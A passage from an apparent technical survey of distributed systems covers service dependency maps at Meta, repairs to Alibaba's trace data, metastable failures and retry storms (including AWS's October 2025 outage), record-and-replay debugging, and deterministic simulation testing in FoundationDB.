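The number of lines on the map is unclear. The body of the paper gives 393,622 for all 18,500 services, but the summary of its findings gives "over 180,000", with no explanation. Huye's dissertation repeats both figures. Each line starts at one service, so there can't be more lines than the number of services multiplied by the average number that each one calls. That limit is about 222,000 for all the services, which had an average of 12, and about 111,000 for the 7,400 left after some exclusions, which had an average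 of 15. The figure of "over 180,000" therefore can't be a count for those 7,400 alone, and 393,622 is too high even for all the services unless it counts something different, such as each line once from each end. The map is sparse on either figure, since even 393,622 lines would be about 1 in 870 of those needed to join every service to every other.

The exclusions matter because the word "service" does not have one meaning in Meta's records. On an average day, about 60% of the service names came from one platform that hosts machine-learning models for teams inside the company. Its engineers gave each team's model a separate service name so that Meta's scheduling software could start and scale each one independently, and as a result the platform appeared in the logs as thousands of services. The scheduler for machine-learning training jobs, by contrast, appeared as one service with over 270,000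 instances. Huye and colleagues called both cases "ill-fitting" and recalculated their results without them, which left 7,400 services and 11.2 million instances. They excluded the two that distorted the results most, but had no systematic way to find others, and they note that databases cause a similar problem.

The map also changed constantly. Over the 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared, roughly 270 a day, and 89.7% of them had disappeared for good by the end. The hosting platform accounted for most of this turnover. Of the ill-fitting services, 54% lasted less than a week and none lasted the whole period, compared with 7.7% and 40% of the ordinary services. An engineer who learned the ordinary services in March 2021 would have recognised a fair number of them in December 2022, though their number also grew steadily. Huye and colleagues advise anyone building tools on such a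 map to assume that it is always changing and to check whether it is out of date.

Meta could draw this map because its services mostly call one another through shared software that keeps records, as Google's did. This supports the view that recovery depends on what a company records. But the map still needed interpretation. The logs contained the names of the model-hosting services, but it took a conversation with Meta's engineers to learn what those names meant.

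### What one request predicts about the next

A map combines many requests. Huye and colleagues also examined how similar individual requests are, using 6.5 million traces from a single day. The traces covered managing advertisements, refreshing the notifications tab, and ranking items such as the posts in a feed.

| | Advertisements | Notifications | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 3.2 million | 87,000 | 3.3 million |
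| Median pieces of work in a trace | 2 | 498 | 4 |
| Most pieces of work in a trace | 253,877 | 81,859 | 113,790 |
| Median depth of calls | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Calling operations with a usual set of callees | 80.2% | 71.9% | 81.6% |

A piece of work here means one service handling one call. Large traces were wide rather than deep, often because a service fetched items from many storage machines at once.

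Knowing where a request entered the system did not predict what its trace would look like, but predicting one step at a time worked better. Between 53% and 73% of operations called nothing or only one other operation, and these were easy to predict. Most of the operations that made calls had one set of callees that they used more than half the time. But they also used many other sets, 28 on average for advertisements and notifications, and an operation's name did not predict how many calls it would make or whether they would run at the same time. Knowing the set of callees as well made it easier to predict whether the calls would run at the same time.

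These traces probably make Meta's tracing look better than it is. Huye and colleagues picked activities important enough that their teams were likely to have set up tracing properly, and the traces made up only 0.5% of those that Meta collected that day. Even so, many were incomplete. A call path stopped early when a service had reached its recording limit, when records were lost, or when a service had no tracing. In the ranking traces, 80% of the call paths that reached a depth of three ended this way, and none of the ends could be identified as databases, which usually call nothing further. The average ranking trace was only 2.3 calls deep, so most never got that far. For those that did, nobody could tell from the traces what came next. Because of these gaps, the researchers didn't try to predict the overall size of a trace.

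### Repairing Alibaba's traces

Outsiders can't check the Meta study against the original traces, because Meta published only summary data. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, released about 20 million traces from 12 hours in 2021 and an estimated 13 billion or more from 13 days in 2022. In their talk slides, Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) counted 137 papers citing Alibaba's original analysis. The accompanying paper, *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024), was the first systematic check of whether the data were sound.

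Alibaba gives each call a number that encodes its position. If call 0.2 leads to another call, that one is 0.2.1, and a call made in turn by the service it reaches is 0.2.1.1. Suppose the shop used the same scheme, and a trace contained these records:

```
number     caller           receiver
0.2        checkout         delivery
0.2.1      (no record)
0.2.1.1    route planner    map database
```

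A call numbered 0.2.1 must have existed, because 0.2.1.1 came from it. Its caller must be the delivery service, which received 0.2, and its receiver must be the route planner, which sent 0.2.1.1. Casper, a program Huye and colleagues wrote, uses this reasoning to restore missing lines throughout the data.

If 0.2.1.1 were also missing and the next record were 0.2.1.1.1, Casper could infer that two calls were missing but not the name of the service between them. Programming mistakes cause a different problem. The delivery service might call the route planner twice and wrongly number both calls 0.2.1. Casper can detect that there were at least two calls and renumber them, but it can't determine which one led to the map database, so it removes the map database call and everything below it.

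| | 2021 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| Traces where a call lacks one of its two records | 99.48% | 85.77% |
| Traces with at least one call missing entirely | 35.23% | 11.42% |
| Traces with a complete structure before repair | 58.32% | 86.42% |
| Traces with a complete structure after repair | 83.82% | 98.6% |

Alibaba records most calls at both ends, so a trace can lose one record of a pair and still have a complete structure. The last two rows come from samples of about 2.2 million and 5.1 million traces. A trace may also pass as complete when it isn't, because if the last call in a chain is missing, there is no later number to reveal the gap.

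How researchers handle flawed traces considerably changes their picture of the system. In the 2021 data, discarding every trace with a structural fault left an average of 12 calls per trace, while repairing them gave 33. Larger traces have more calls that can go missing, so discarding flawed ones removes the large requests that an engineer would most want to understand. Huye warns that Alibaba's original analysis used a larger version of the 2021 data without mentioning these faults, so its conclusions about the shape of requests may be wrong.

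Newer measurements suggest that the problem isn't peculiar to Alibaba. Huye found a gap, meaning at least one missing call in the middle of a path, in 41.21% of traces from an hour of Alibaba's 2021 data, 9.72% from an hour of its 2022 data and 5.72% of the 531,085 traces released by Uber. Uber's format links each piece of work only to its parent, so it shows a missing parent but not a missing last call, and the share of Uber traces with missing calls may be higher. Huye describes the work as unfinished, so the figures may change.

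Engineers can't reliably fill the gaps with statistics. If a service always makes the same calls, they can work out what is missing from other traces. But in the 2021 data, 40.49% of callers, which made 59.73% of all calls, varied in ways that made this impossible. Huye also thinks overloaded machines are the most likely to lose records. That would make overloads harder to diagnose, because records would be missing from when the system behaved unusually.

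The dissertation proposes a remedy that Huye calls a bridge. Each request carries a compact summary of the path it has taken so far, and later services store it with their own records. If a record in the middle goes missing, later summaries still contain the request's earlier path. A summary can disappear only if the request fails. Huye built a prototype on OpenTelemetry and found that it added little overhead, but has not yet reported how accurately it restores real traces.

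### What the map is good for

If customers complain about slow orders, an engineer with a good map can start with the services that the checkout depends on, directly or through others, and ignore the rest. Landau and colleagues demonstrate this with an application of 12 services. Engineers can also use the map to list the services that might suffer if they switch one off. At Meta, such a list for the store of passwords and keys would have included over 14,000 direct callers.

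A map can also be the basis for a simulation. *Model Discovery and Graph Simulation* (2025) builds a map from the traces of a test application and proposes redrawing it every time the code changes. The simulation removes services from the map at random and counts how often a request can still reach everything it needs. Suppose that each of the shop's four services works 99% of the time, independently of the others. An order that needs all four succeeds 0.99⁴ of the time, or 96.1%. But if the delivery booking waits in a queue, an order can succeed while the delivery service is down, and the figure rises to 97.0%. The line from checkout to delivery looks the same on the map in both cases, so somebody has to know which kind of call it is.

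A line on the map also doesn't show how long the caller will wait, how often it will retry, or what it will do if it gets no response. The shop's map has one line from the checkout to payment and one from payment to the bank, whether a click sends the bank one call or nine. A map also omits what the messages mean, so it wouldn't have helped Google's engineers foresee the user-ID outage.

Some dependencies aren't calls. A mistake in the library that Fagbola's nine banking services share could affect all of them, even those that never call each other. A map of calls would not show that dependency or the two configuration faults that none of Zhou's students could solve.

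## Whether knowing the parts lets one predict the whole: retry storms and metastable failures

By reading each service's code, an engineer can find the timeouts and retry limits that a dependency map omits. The engineer might still fail to predict how the system will behave during a sale, because some overloads continue after their cause is gone, even when every service works as its programmers intended.

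Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, gave a general account of such cases, which they found much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. A metastable failure is one that its own effects keep going after the event that triggered it has ended. They distinguished three states:

- In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from a temporary overload.
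- In the vulnerable state, the system handles its load without trouble, but a temporary overload can tip it into lasting failure.
- In the metastable failure state, the system is permanently overloaded and does very little useful work.

The trigger is the event that causes the temporary overload, such as a burst of customers or a broken machine. The sustaining effect is the feedback that keeps the overload going afterwards. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, urged anyone who runs large distributed systems to read the paper, but thought it overstated its novelty because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

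### A retry storm, step by step

The most common sustaining effect is the retry storm, an overload caused by clients resending failed requests. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) extended the 2021 account and collected real cases in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. In their talk on the paper, Huang and colleagues gave the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, whose clients wait one second for an answer and then resend the request once.

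1. On an ordinary day 700 requests arrive each second, and the server answers them promptly.
2. Another program on the same machine starts to use the processor, and the server's capacity drops to 600 requests a second. The queue now grows by 100 every second.
3. After six seconds the queue holds 600 requests, which take a full second to clear. Clients begin to time out and send their requests again. Soon 1,400 requests arrive each second, 700 new ones and 700 repeats.
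4. The other program stops, and the server's capacity returns to 1,000. Requests still arrive at 1,400 a second, so the queue goes on growing.

By the time the server reaches a request, the client that sent it has timed out. The server runs at full speed but does little useful work, and clients keep sending each request twice because no answers arrive in time. If the interference had lasted only five seconds, no client would have waited a full second, and the server would have cleared its queue in less than two more seconds.

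Neither program has a bug. Trying again gets a client through brief faults, and answering requests in order of arrival is a reasonable rule for a server. Huang and colleagues showed how to find the load below which such a system always recovers. If retries are the only sustaining effect, the calculation is:

```
stable threshold = normal capacity / most times a client sends one request
                 = 1,000 / 2
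                 = 500 requests a second
```

Below 500, the server can keep up even if every client sends every request twice. Between 500 and 1,000, it is vulnerable because doubled requests would exceed its capacity. At 700, it had 30% spare capacity, and its traces on an ordinary day would have looked like those of a stable server.

The threshold shows when recovery is certain, but it is much harder to work out where failure begins. Huang and colleagues found this when they set off retry storms in MongoDB, a widely used database, running as three copies. Clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers took processor time away from the main copy for a few seconds, then restored it.

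| Processor time removed | For how long | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The researchers let each run continue for 500 seconds to check for a late recovery. A difference of two percentage points of processor time, or of one second, separated a brief disturbance from a lasting failure. An engineer couldn't find that boundary by reading the code alone, because it also depends on the machine and the load.

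Splitting a system into services can make the amplification much larger. The shop's checkout and payment services could together turn one click into nine calls to the bank. Suppose that the customer's phone app also tries the checkout up to three times, and that the payment service reaches the bank through a card-processing company that tries three times as well. If the bank answers none of the calls, one click produces 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls. A bank that can handle 8,100 calls a second could serve 8,100 orders a second on an ordinary day, but by the formula it is sure to recover from an overload only if it receives fewer than 100 orders a second. Calculating that figure requires the limit on attempts from each of four programs, which belong to four organisations, or at least four teams.

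### How often these failures happen

Bronson and colleagues had claimed that the pattern was common but gave no data on its frequency. Huang and colleagues therefore searched more than 600 public incident reports from large cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, an effect that multiplied the work, and typical repairs such as refusing some of the traffic. They found 21 cases, and a detailed case from inside Twitter brought the total to 22, from 11 organisations. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement and marked several cases as only plausible.

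Mistakes by engineers, such as faulty configuration or code, accounted for about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load. Nearly half of the incidents had more than one trigger. On the Friday before a holiday weekend in July 2021, for example, Microsoft's engineers rushed out code with a bug that used extra processor time. The system may have looked healthy because there was little traffic, but it became overloaded when people returned to work.

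Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The others had causes such as resource-intensive error handling or programs competing for the same locked data. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

At most 3.5% of the reports described metastable failures, but these included some very serious outages. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable, and retries helped sustain all four. The proportion is probably lower among Amazon's everyday faults, because AWS commits to a public summary only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, and a failure that doesn't end by itself is more likely to grow that large.

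Huang and colleagues also describe a 2014 power loss that led to an overload at SimpleDB, an AWS database. Its storage servers kept retrying requests to a service that confirmed their membership of the system, and stopped serving data after several attempts failed. Engineers concluded that the servers had stopped retrying too early and should keep going. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries make this kind of failure worse. About a year later, storage servers at DynamoDB, another Amazon database, kept retrying for membership data and caused a similar outage.

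Spotify had a similar problem in 2013. After one retry storm, its engineers added more logging for failed requests so that they could see the cause next time. In the next storm, the extra logging made each retry use more resources and added to the overload, which complicates the view that better records make a decomposed system easier to understand.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

DynamoDB failed again on 19 October 2025, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), the failure began with two copies of a program that updates the service's network addresses. One copy, which had become unusually slow, wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list, leaving DynamoDB with no address from 11:48 PM Pacific time.

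Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 AM, but EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, didn't fully recover until 1:50 PM. Whether this slow recovery was a metastable failure depends on which part of it one looks at.

The clearest case is the program that manages EC2's physical servers. It holds a lease on each server and has to check in with the server every few minutes to keep the lease. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for two and a half hours while DynamoDB was down. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before it could finish, and each timeout put more work in the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other things, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the program's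 machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM the program had renewed every lease.

This fits the definition well. The trigger had ended, the program's own repeated attempts kept it overloaded for nearly two hours, and it recovered after people cut the load and cleared the queue. The program might eventually have recovered on its own, but AWS wrote that it was "unable to make forward progress".

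The next delay looks more like an ordinary backlog. A program that sends network settings to new virtual machines had hours of changes to work through, and it didn't return to normal speed until 10:36 AM. AWS doesn't describe any way the delay itself created more work.

The load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, are harder to classify. Some new machines had not yet received their network settings, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing, and the system kept taking machines out of service and putting them back. The added load slowed the health-check system, which caused automatic removal of still more capacity. Engineers stopped this feedback loop at 9:36 AM by turning off the automatic removal, an hour before the network settings had caught up. Because the delay that triggered the loop was still present, nobody can say whether the loop would have continued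 without it.

An inspector who read only the lease program would have found a sensible rule to renew any lease that has run out. But whether the program ever finishes depends on how many servers have lost their leases at once and how long each attempt may take. AWS already tested its systems at large scale, and it promised new tests for this recovery.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of retries. If clients retry each request at most twice, they can at most triple the load. Without a cap, recovery isn't certain at any load.

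A retry budget is stricter because it limits retries to a share of ordinary traffic. With a 10% budget, 700 requests a second become at most 770, and the server in the example is stable up to about 909. But if 20% of requests fail for a moment, clients can retry only half of them, and the other customers get an error that a retry might have avoided. The increases also compound across layers. With a 10% budget at each of four layers, 700 requests can become 700 × 1.1⁴, or 1,025, which overloads the server again.

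With exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after every failure, from one second to two and then four. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that this ended the retry storm in their model, in which all the clients act in concert. Backoff is less effective when customers act independently. If 700 new customers arrive each second, and each fails and retries once, there will eventually be 700 retries a second whether they wait one second or ten. Backoff still delays the extra load, which gives the trigger more time to end.

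Farahbakhsh and colleagues preferred to change the server so that it queues new requests separately from repeats and answers the new ones first. The clients that sent the new requests then get their answers in time and don't retry. The server must be able to recognise a repeat, which the shop's payment service can do only because the checkout attaches an order number to each charge.

Once a system is stuck, engineers usually turn to load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that others can succeed. They used it in more than half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied. It is hard to know how much to refuse. In the example, the load must fall below 500, so the server has to turn away more than 200 of every 700 customers. If it turns away only 100, the other 600 still send 1,200 requests.

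Twitter's engineers encountered this problem while testing a core service under peak load. They shed load in stages until it returned to its pre-test level, but the share of successful requests stayed below target until they restarted the service. A long queue had filled the service's memory, so it spent more of its time on garbage collection, which reclaims memory that is no longer needed. That slowed its work and lengthened the queue. The sustaining effect reduced capacity without adding requests, so counting retries would not have revealed it.

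Adding machines raises the stable threshold, but often not fast enough. If a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 99% of requests and then fails, the database behind it receives 100 times its usual load. A company could avoid the vulnerable state by keeping its load very low. One cluster in the study ran at 10% to 30% of capacity and recovered by itself from a severe overload. But a cache that handles 90% of requests lets a database that can answer 300 a second support 3,000, and few companies would give up that extra capacity. In the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024), one of the researchers behind both papers, calls avoiding the vulnerable state a "moot solution" because it is sometimes impossible.

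### Predicting the tipping point

If systems must run in the vulnerable state, engineers need to know how vulnerable those systems are. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) describe a set of tools that several of them use at AWS. They argue that testing alone isn't enough because there are too many combinations of settings and loads to try, so they start with a quick, rough model and use the results from each tool to decide what to try in the next.

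| Tool | What it represents | Time for an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | The system's average behaviour, as probabilities | Seconds |
| Simulation | Every request, queue and timer, without real machines | Minutes |
| Emulation | Real machines and network software, with a pause in place of the service's work | Hours |
| Stress test | The service itself | Hours or more |

A Markov chain is a set of states with the probability of moving from each to the others. Each state here consists of the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting to be retried. The example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 5. Its clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. When the queue is short, it will most likely shrink towards empty. Once about 40 requests are in the queue and at least 30 are waiting to be retried, the queue will most likely grow long and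 stay long.

They then simulated the server with a surge of 15 requests a second for ten minutes, after which the load returned to 5. With a queue that could hold 150 requests, the server did not recover in the half hour that followed, but with a limit of 35 it did. The difference is probably due to how long requests wait. At 10 requests a second, a request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and its client gives up long before then. At the back of a queue of 35 it waits 3.5 seconds, so the server's answer is still useful. The formula for the stable threshold gives only 10 / 6, or about 1.7 requests a second, because it doesn't account for the queue's length.

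This is a real prediction, from a few lines of description, about a setting that many programmers would regard as harmless. But the Markov chain becomes less accurate as retries multiply, which is when engineers most need it. In the emulation, the share of requests that were retries after the surge was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They had simulated at most three services that depend on one another. They also reported that none of the models has much practical value to the people who run a service until a stress test on the actual system confirms it.

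### Proving that a system recovers

Farahbakhsh and colleagues first give each part a number for how far it is from its goal, chosen so that the part's own actions never increase it. For a server, this is the number of queued requests beyond what it can handle in one step. For the clients, it is the number of unanswered requests beyond a normal level. Each number falls to zero if the part's surroundings are favourable.

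Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable fault as a loop of parts in which each can raise the number that describes the next, or stop it from falling. For example, clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server then spends its time answering old retries, so the clients' unanswered requests pile up. They prove that a system without such a loop can't have a metastable failure, provided that the numbers describe the system properly. Engineers can look for a loop by checking the parts two at a time. A system with a loop may still recover, depending on the order in which things happen, and the second half of the method is about controlling that order.

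They applied it to an incident at a large gaming platform. A manager program kept a minimum number of machines, called workers, awake. If a worker stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke another. After several workers crashed, the rest became too overloaded to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Sleep took effect at once, but waking took longer, so the few workers still active had even more work and also stopped sending signals. The replacements were then overloaded in the same way. The number of active workers continued to rise and fall after the crashed machines had recovered.

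In the new design the manager delays each sleep command by more than the time a worker needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a signal. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 for a signal, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The proof starts from any state in which a temporary series of crashes might leave the system, and has three steps:

1. At every moment the manager has enough workers awake or on the way to waking.
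2. No sleep command takes effect until the workers that are due to wake have done so.
3. Once enough workers are awake, none is overloaded, so all of them send their signals and the manager has no reason to put any to sleep.

The manager works without information about why workers fall silent. This is a considerable strength, because an engineer could have written the design before the incident. However, the proof covers a simplified model of the system, not the platform's actual code. It assumes that the crashes end, that an overload disappears as soon as enough workers are awake, and that the engineer has estimated the waking time correctly. If waking takes 80 seconds, the proof no longer holds for a delay of 75 seconds.

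### Reasoning from parts, or from a model of the whole

Isaacs and colleagues' tools mostly replace reasoning from the parts. They model a service using only the time each request takes and the service's queues, threads, timeouts and retries, leaving out what the service does for its users. An engineer could run the model without having read a payment service's code, and would still need the model after understanding that code perfectly.

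The pairwise check comes closer to what Parnas wanted, because an engineer can consider two parts and ignore the others. But it isn't fully local, because the engineer needs a complete list of which parts affect which, and the researchers had difficulty drawing such a map at Meta. The list must also include effects that don't pass through any interface. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention a data centre where the air conditioning failed. A machine overheated, and a temperature-control program put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again. The two programs affected each other through the machine's temperature, which software designers rarely model.

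The frame rule lets a programmer ignore the rest of memory because a command touches only certain cells. Requests to an overloaded server can't be separated this way, because each one delays all those behind it. An engineer therefore needs to know four things about each part that are seldom in its interface: how many requests it can handle, how long its queue may grow, how long it waits for a reply and how often it retries. If every team published these figures, an engineer could model the shop without reading any of its code. The teams would have to measure the figures, which would change with each new machine or version.

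Monoliths can fail in these ways too. Huang and colleagues reproduced Twitter's garbage-collection failure in a single Java program that called no other service. They also built an ordinary web application with one database and a cache. When they deleted the most popular items from the cache, requests went to the database and slowed it so much that the application timed out before it could put the results back in the cache. The cache stayed nearly empty and the database stayed overloaded. The shop's monolith could fail in the same way, and the retries would come from impatient customers who press "buy" again. Those retries could multiply at fewer layers, because a call between modules inside the program doesn't normally time out and start again.

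## Whether a failure can be reproduced: replay and deterministic simulation

Huang and colleagues could set off an overload in MongoDB whenever they liked, because they controlled the machines, the load and the trigger. Engineers investigating a real failure control none of these, and a failure they can't reproduce is hard to explain. They can't pause the program just before it goes wrong. If they change the code and the failure doesn't recur, they can't tell whether the change fixed it.

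### Why the same inputs give different runs

A program that sorts a list does the same thing every time. A distributed system usually doesn't. Engineers call this nondeterminism, meaning that the same inputs can produce different runs because of timing, ordering or chance. The shop has five main sources of it:

- Thread scheduling: the operating system decides which of a program's threads runs next, and may decide differently each time.
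- Message order: two requests sent to the stock service at nearly the same moment can arrive in either order.
- Clocks: code that reads the time gets a new answer on every run.
- Random numbers: the checkout may wait a random time before a retry, so that customers don't all retry together.
- Outside services: the bank may answer in 50 milliseconds, in two seconds or not at all.

The number of possible runs grows quickly as processes are added. Suppose two processes take five steps each, and each keeps its own steps in order. Choosing which five of the ten places go to the first process determines the ordering, so there are 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 orderings. With three processes of five steps each, there are 756,756.

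Some bugs appear in only some of the orderings. Say the shop has made its charges idempotent, so that the payment service checks the order number before it calls the bank. The service runs as two copies, and the checkout's first request and its retry may reach different ones. Each copy does this:

1. Receive the request.
2. Look up the order number among past charges.
3. If it isn't there, ask the bank for the money.
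4. Record the order number as charged.
5. Reply to the checkout.

The customer pays once if either copy finishes step 4 before the other starts step 2, which happens in 52 of the 252 orderings. In the other 200, both copies look up the number before either records it, and she pays twice.

Tests would still almost never show the bug, because the orderings aren't equally likely. The retry is sent two seconds after the first request. On a developer's laptop, a stand-in for the bank answers at once, so the first request has always finished by then. The two requests overlap only when the bank takes about two seconds or more, as it did for order 1041.

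### Recording a run and playing it back

One remedy is to record a run in enough detail to force an identical one later. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, describe rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, so the same instructions working on the same data give the same results. rr therefore records only what the processor can't work out again:

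- the results of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to read a file or receive a message;
- the exact points at which the operating system interrupted a thread or switched to another, measured with a counter in the processor that tracks the thread's progress.

rr also runs only one thread at a time. If two threads could use the same memory at the same instant, the outcome would depend on chance in a way that rr doesn't record.

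During replay, the program executes its instructions again. When it reaches a system call, rr skips the call and writes the recorded result into the program's memory. rr also switches threads at the recorded points. A replayed payment program would receive the bank's recorded reply at the same place in its code, without contacting the bank, and fail in the same way every time. Engineers can also use rr to step backwards through a run, such as from a wrong value to the instruction that wrote it.

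O'Callahan and colleagues measured the cost on a laptop, as a multiple of the normal running time:

| Task | While recording | During replay |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox's tests of web forms | 1.49 | 1.01 |
| A network test of Samba, a file-sharing program | 1.57 | 1.23 |
| A JavaScript speed test | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Compiling a program with eight jobs at once | 7.85 | 11.93 |

Compiling slows down most because it normally uses several processors at once and starts 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived. The Samba test produced about 7 megabytes of log per second of normal running. At that rate, a service would record nearly 600 gigabytes a day, so rr suits a failing test better than a busy payment service. Running one thread at a time also hides some bugs. O'Callahan and colleagues note that rr can still catch errors that depend on when threads switch, but not those that arise when several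 processors see changes to memory in different orders.

Recording many machines is harder than recording one. rr can put everything in order because it controls which thread runs, but making four services on four machines take turns would severely slow the shop. Each machine therefore has to make its own recording, and an engineer has to align the recordings. Otherwise the payment service's replay might handle a request before the checkout's replay has sent it.

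Geels, Altekar and colleagues built an early replay tool called liblog, presented in *Replay Debugging for Distributed Applications* (2006). Each process logs the full contents of every message it receives, so an engineer can replay the process without the sender. Each message also carries a number from a Lamport clock, a counter that Leslie Lamport described in 1978. A process advances its counter as it works and stamps the current value on each message it sends. When it receives a message with a higher stamp, it moves its counter past that value. If the checkout sends a request stamped 40 to a payment service whose counter is at 12, the payment service moves its counter to 41. Receiving a message therefore always has a higher number than sending it, so a replay that follows the numbers never delivers a message before it is sent.

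One of the bugs that Geels and colleagues found this way was in a line of code that picked the larger of two values. The line read the clock twice, once to compare the time and once to return it. The time changed between the two reads, so the result was occasionally wrong. The line had been in the program for over a year.

*Friday*, a second tool described the following year, lets an engineer check rules about all the machines together. Geels, Altekar and colleagues replayed the logs of 62 machines on one workstation, about three times slower than the original run. The machines formed a ring, and the rule was that neighbours must agree on who is next to whom. An equivalent rule for the shop would be that no order has two approved charges, and nobody can test that rule on one service's recording. Replay also gives an engineer more information than tracing, because it recreates everything the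 programs held in memory, not only what somebody chose to put in the spans.

The drawback is again the size of the logs. Geels and colleagues needed only 3 to 6 megabytes an hour for the lightweight programs they worked on, but thought the method unrealistic for databases or streaming video, because everything a process reads goes into its log. Outside services can also make the replay inaccurate. If two of the shop's services communicate through a supplier's queue that drops the stamps, the replay may deliver a message before its sender has sent it. The payment service would still replay correctly, because its log would contain the bank's replies.

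### What it takes to reproduce a real failure

Recording helps only if it was on when the failure happened. Otherwise engineers have to rebuild the failure from complaints and logs. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, found this easier than people tend to think. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures reported in five widely used distributed systems: the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and the data-processing system MapReduce. Two people studied each failure separately, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

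| What was enough to reproduce the failure | Share of the 198 |
|---|---|
| One machine | 37% |
| Two machines at most | 84% |
| Three machines at most | 98% |
| Three events at most, such as a write or a crash | 90% |
| The right events in the right order, with no special timing | 74% |
| A unit test, which is a small automatic test of part of a program | 77% |

An HDFS failure shows how a few harmless events can combine to cause a fault. HDFS keeps several copies of each block of a file. A user uploaded a block while only one storage machine was running, and the controlling machine recorded that version 100 needed to be copied later. The user then added to the block, making it version 101, but the record still listed version 100. When a second storage machine started, the controller told the first to copy version 100. The first machine kept rejecting the request because it held version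 101. The block stayed without a spare copy, although nothing had crashed and no message had been lost.

Timing mattered in 51 failures. In 27 of these, the only timing requirement was that an outside event arrive before or after some internal step, which a tester can arrange. Of the other 24, 20 came from threads interleaving inside one program. These 20 were much harder to reproduce, and adding a single line of logging could make one disappear. So the least repeatable failures in the sample mostly came from threads sharing memory, which a monolith may also have, rather than from messages between machines.

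The sample probably makes failures look easier to reproduce than they are. Yuan and colleagues chose failures that developers had confirmed and resolved, and a failure that nobody can repeat is less likely to get that far. Each system was also a single project with its own developers, unlike a shop that depends on a bank. And an engineer who knows that three events are enough to reproduce a failure still has to find out which three. Even in a minimal reproduction, the typical failure produced 824 log messages to search, though for 84% of the failures the log contained all the triggering events.

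### Running the whole system from one seed

In 88% of the failures that needed several events, their order mattered, and people are bad at guessing unusual orders. Deterministic simulation testing is a way to try huge numbers of them. Developers run the whole distributed system in a simulated environment in which one seed number fixes every event. The best-known example is FoundationDB, a database that Apple bought in 2015. According to *Correct and robust, choose both*, its developers worked only in simulation for the first 18 months, before the database sent anything over a real network. It works like this:

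1. All the machines of a database run as parts of one program with one thread.
2. The code never uses the network, disk, clock or random numbers directly. It calls an interface with a real version for customers and a simulated one for tests.
3. The simulator keeps a list of future events sorted by simulated time. It takes the earliest, runs the code that responds to it and adds any new events to the list. Since nothing happens between events, the clock jumps straight to the next one.
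4. Every choice, such as how long a message takes or which machine crashes, comes from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that gives the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.
5. Checks run along the way. If one fails, the developer starts again from the same seed and gets exactly the same run.

Suppose the shop put its services in such a simulator, along with a simulated bank. With one seed, the run might go as follows, in milliseconds of simulated time:

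```
   25   payment copy A looks up order 1041, finds nothing
   30   copy A calls the bank               (delay drawn: 2,285)
2,020   checkout times out and sends the charge again
2,025   payment copy B looks up order 1041, finds nothing
2,030   copy B calls the bank               (delay drawn: 385)
2,315   bank approves the first charge
2,415   bank approves the second charge     CHECK FAILS: two charges
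```

A developer could repeat this in a fraction of a second, add any logging they need without changing the order of events, and stop all the services at the same instant to inspect their state. If the simulator picks each bank delay uniformly at random between 0 and 3,000 milliseconds, about one customer order in three triggers the bug, however rare it is in real life.

The seed reproduces a run only while the code stays the same. If a fix adds one random draw, all the later draws shift, and the old seed produces a different run. A developer who sees the old seed pass after a fix should therefore test many other seeds.

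FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* lists faults that its developers inject, including slow machines, full disks and broken connections. The developers competed to invent the most damaging fault, and the winner, "swizzle-clogging", stops the network connections of a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then restores them in a random order. The developers report running tens of thousands of simulations every night. At 30,000 a night, a bug that appears in one run in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing within ten nights.

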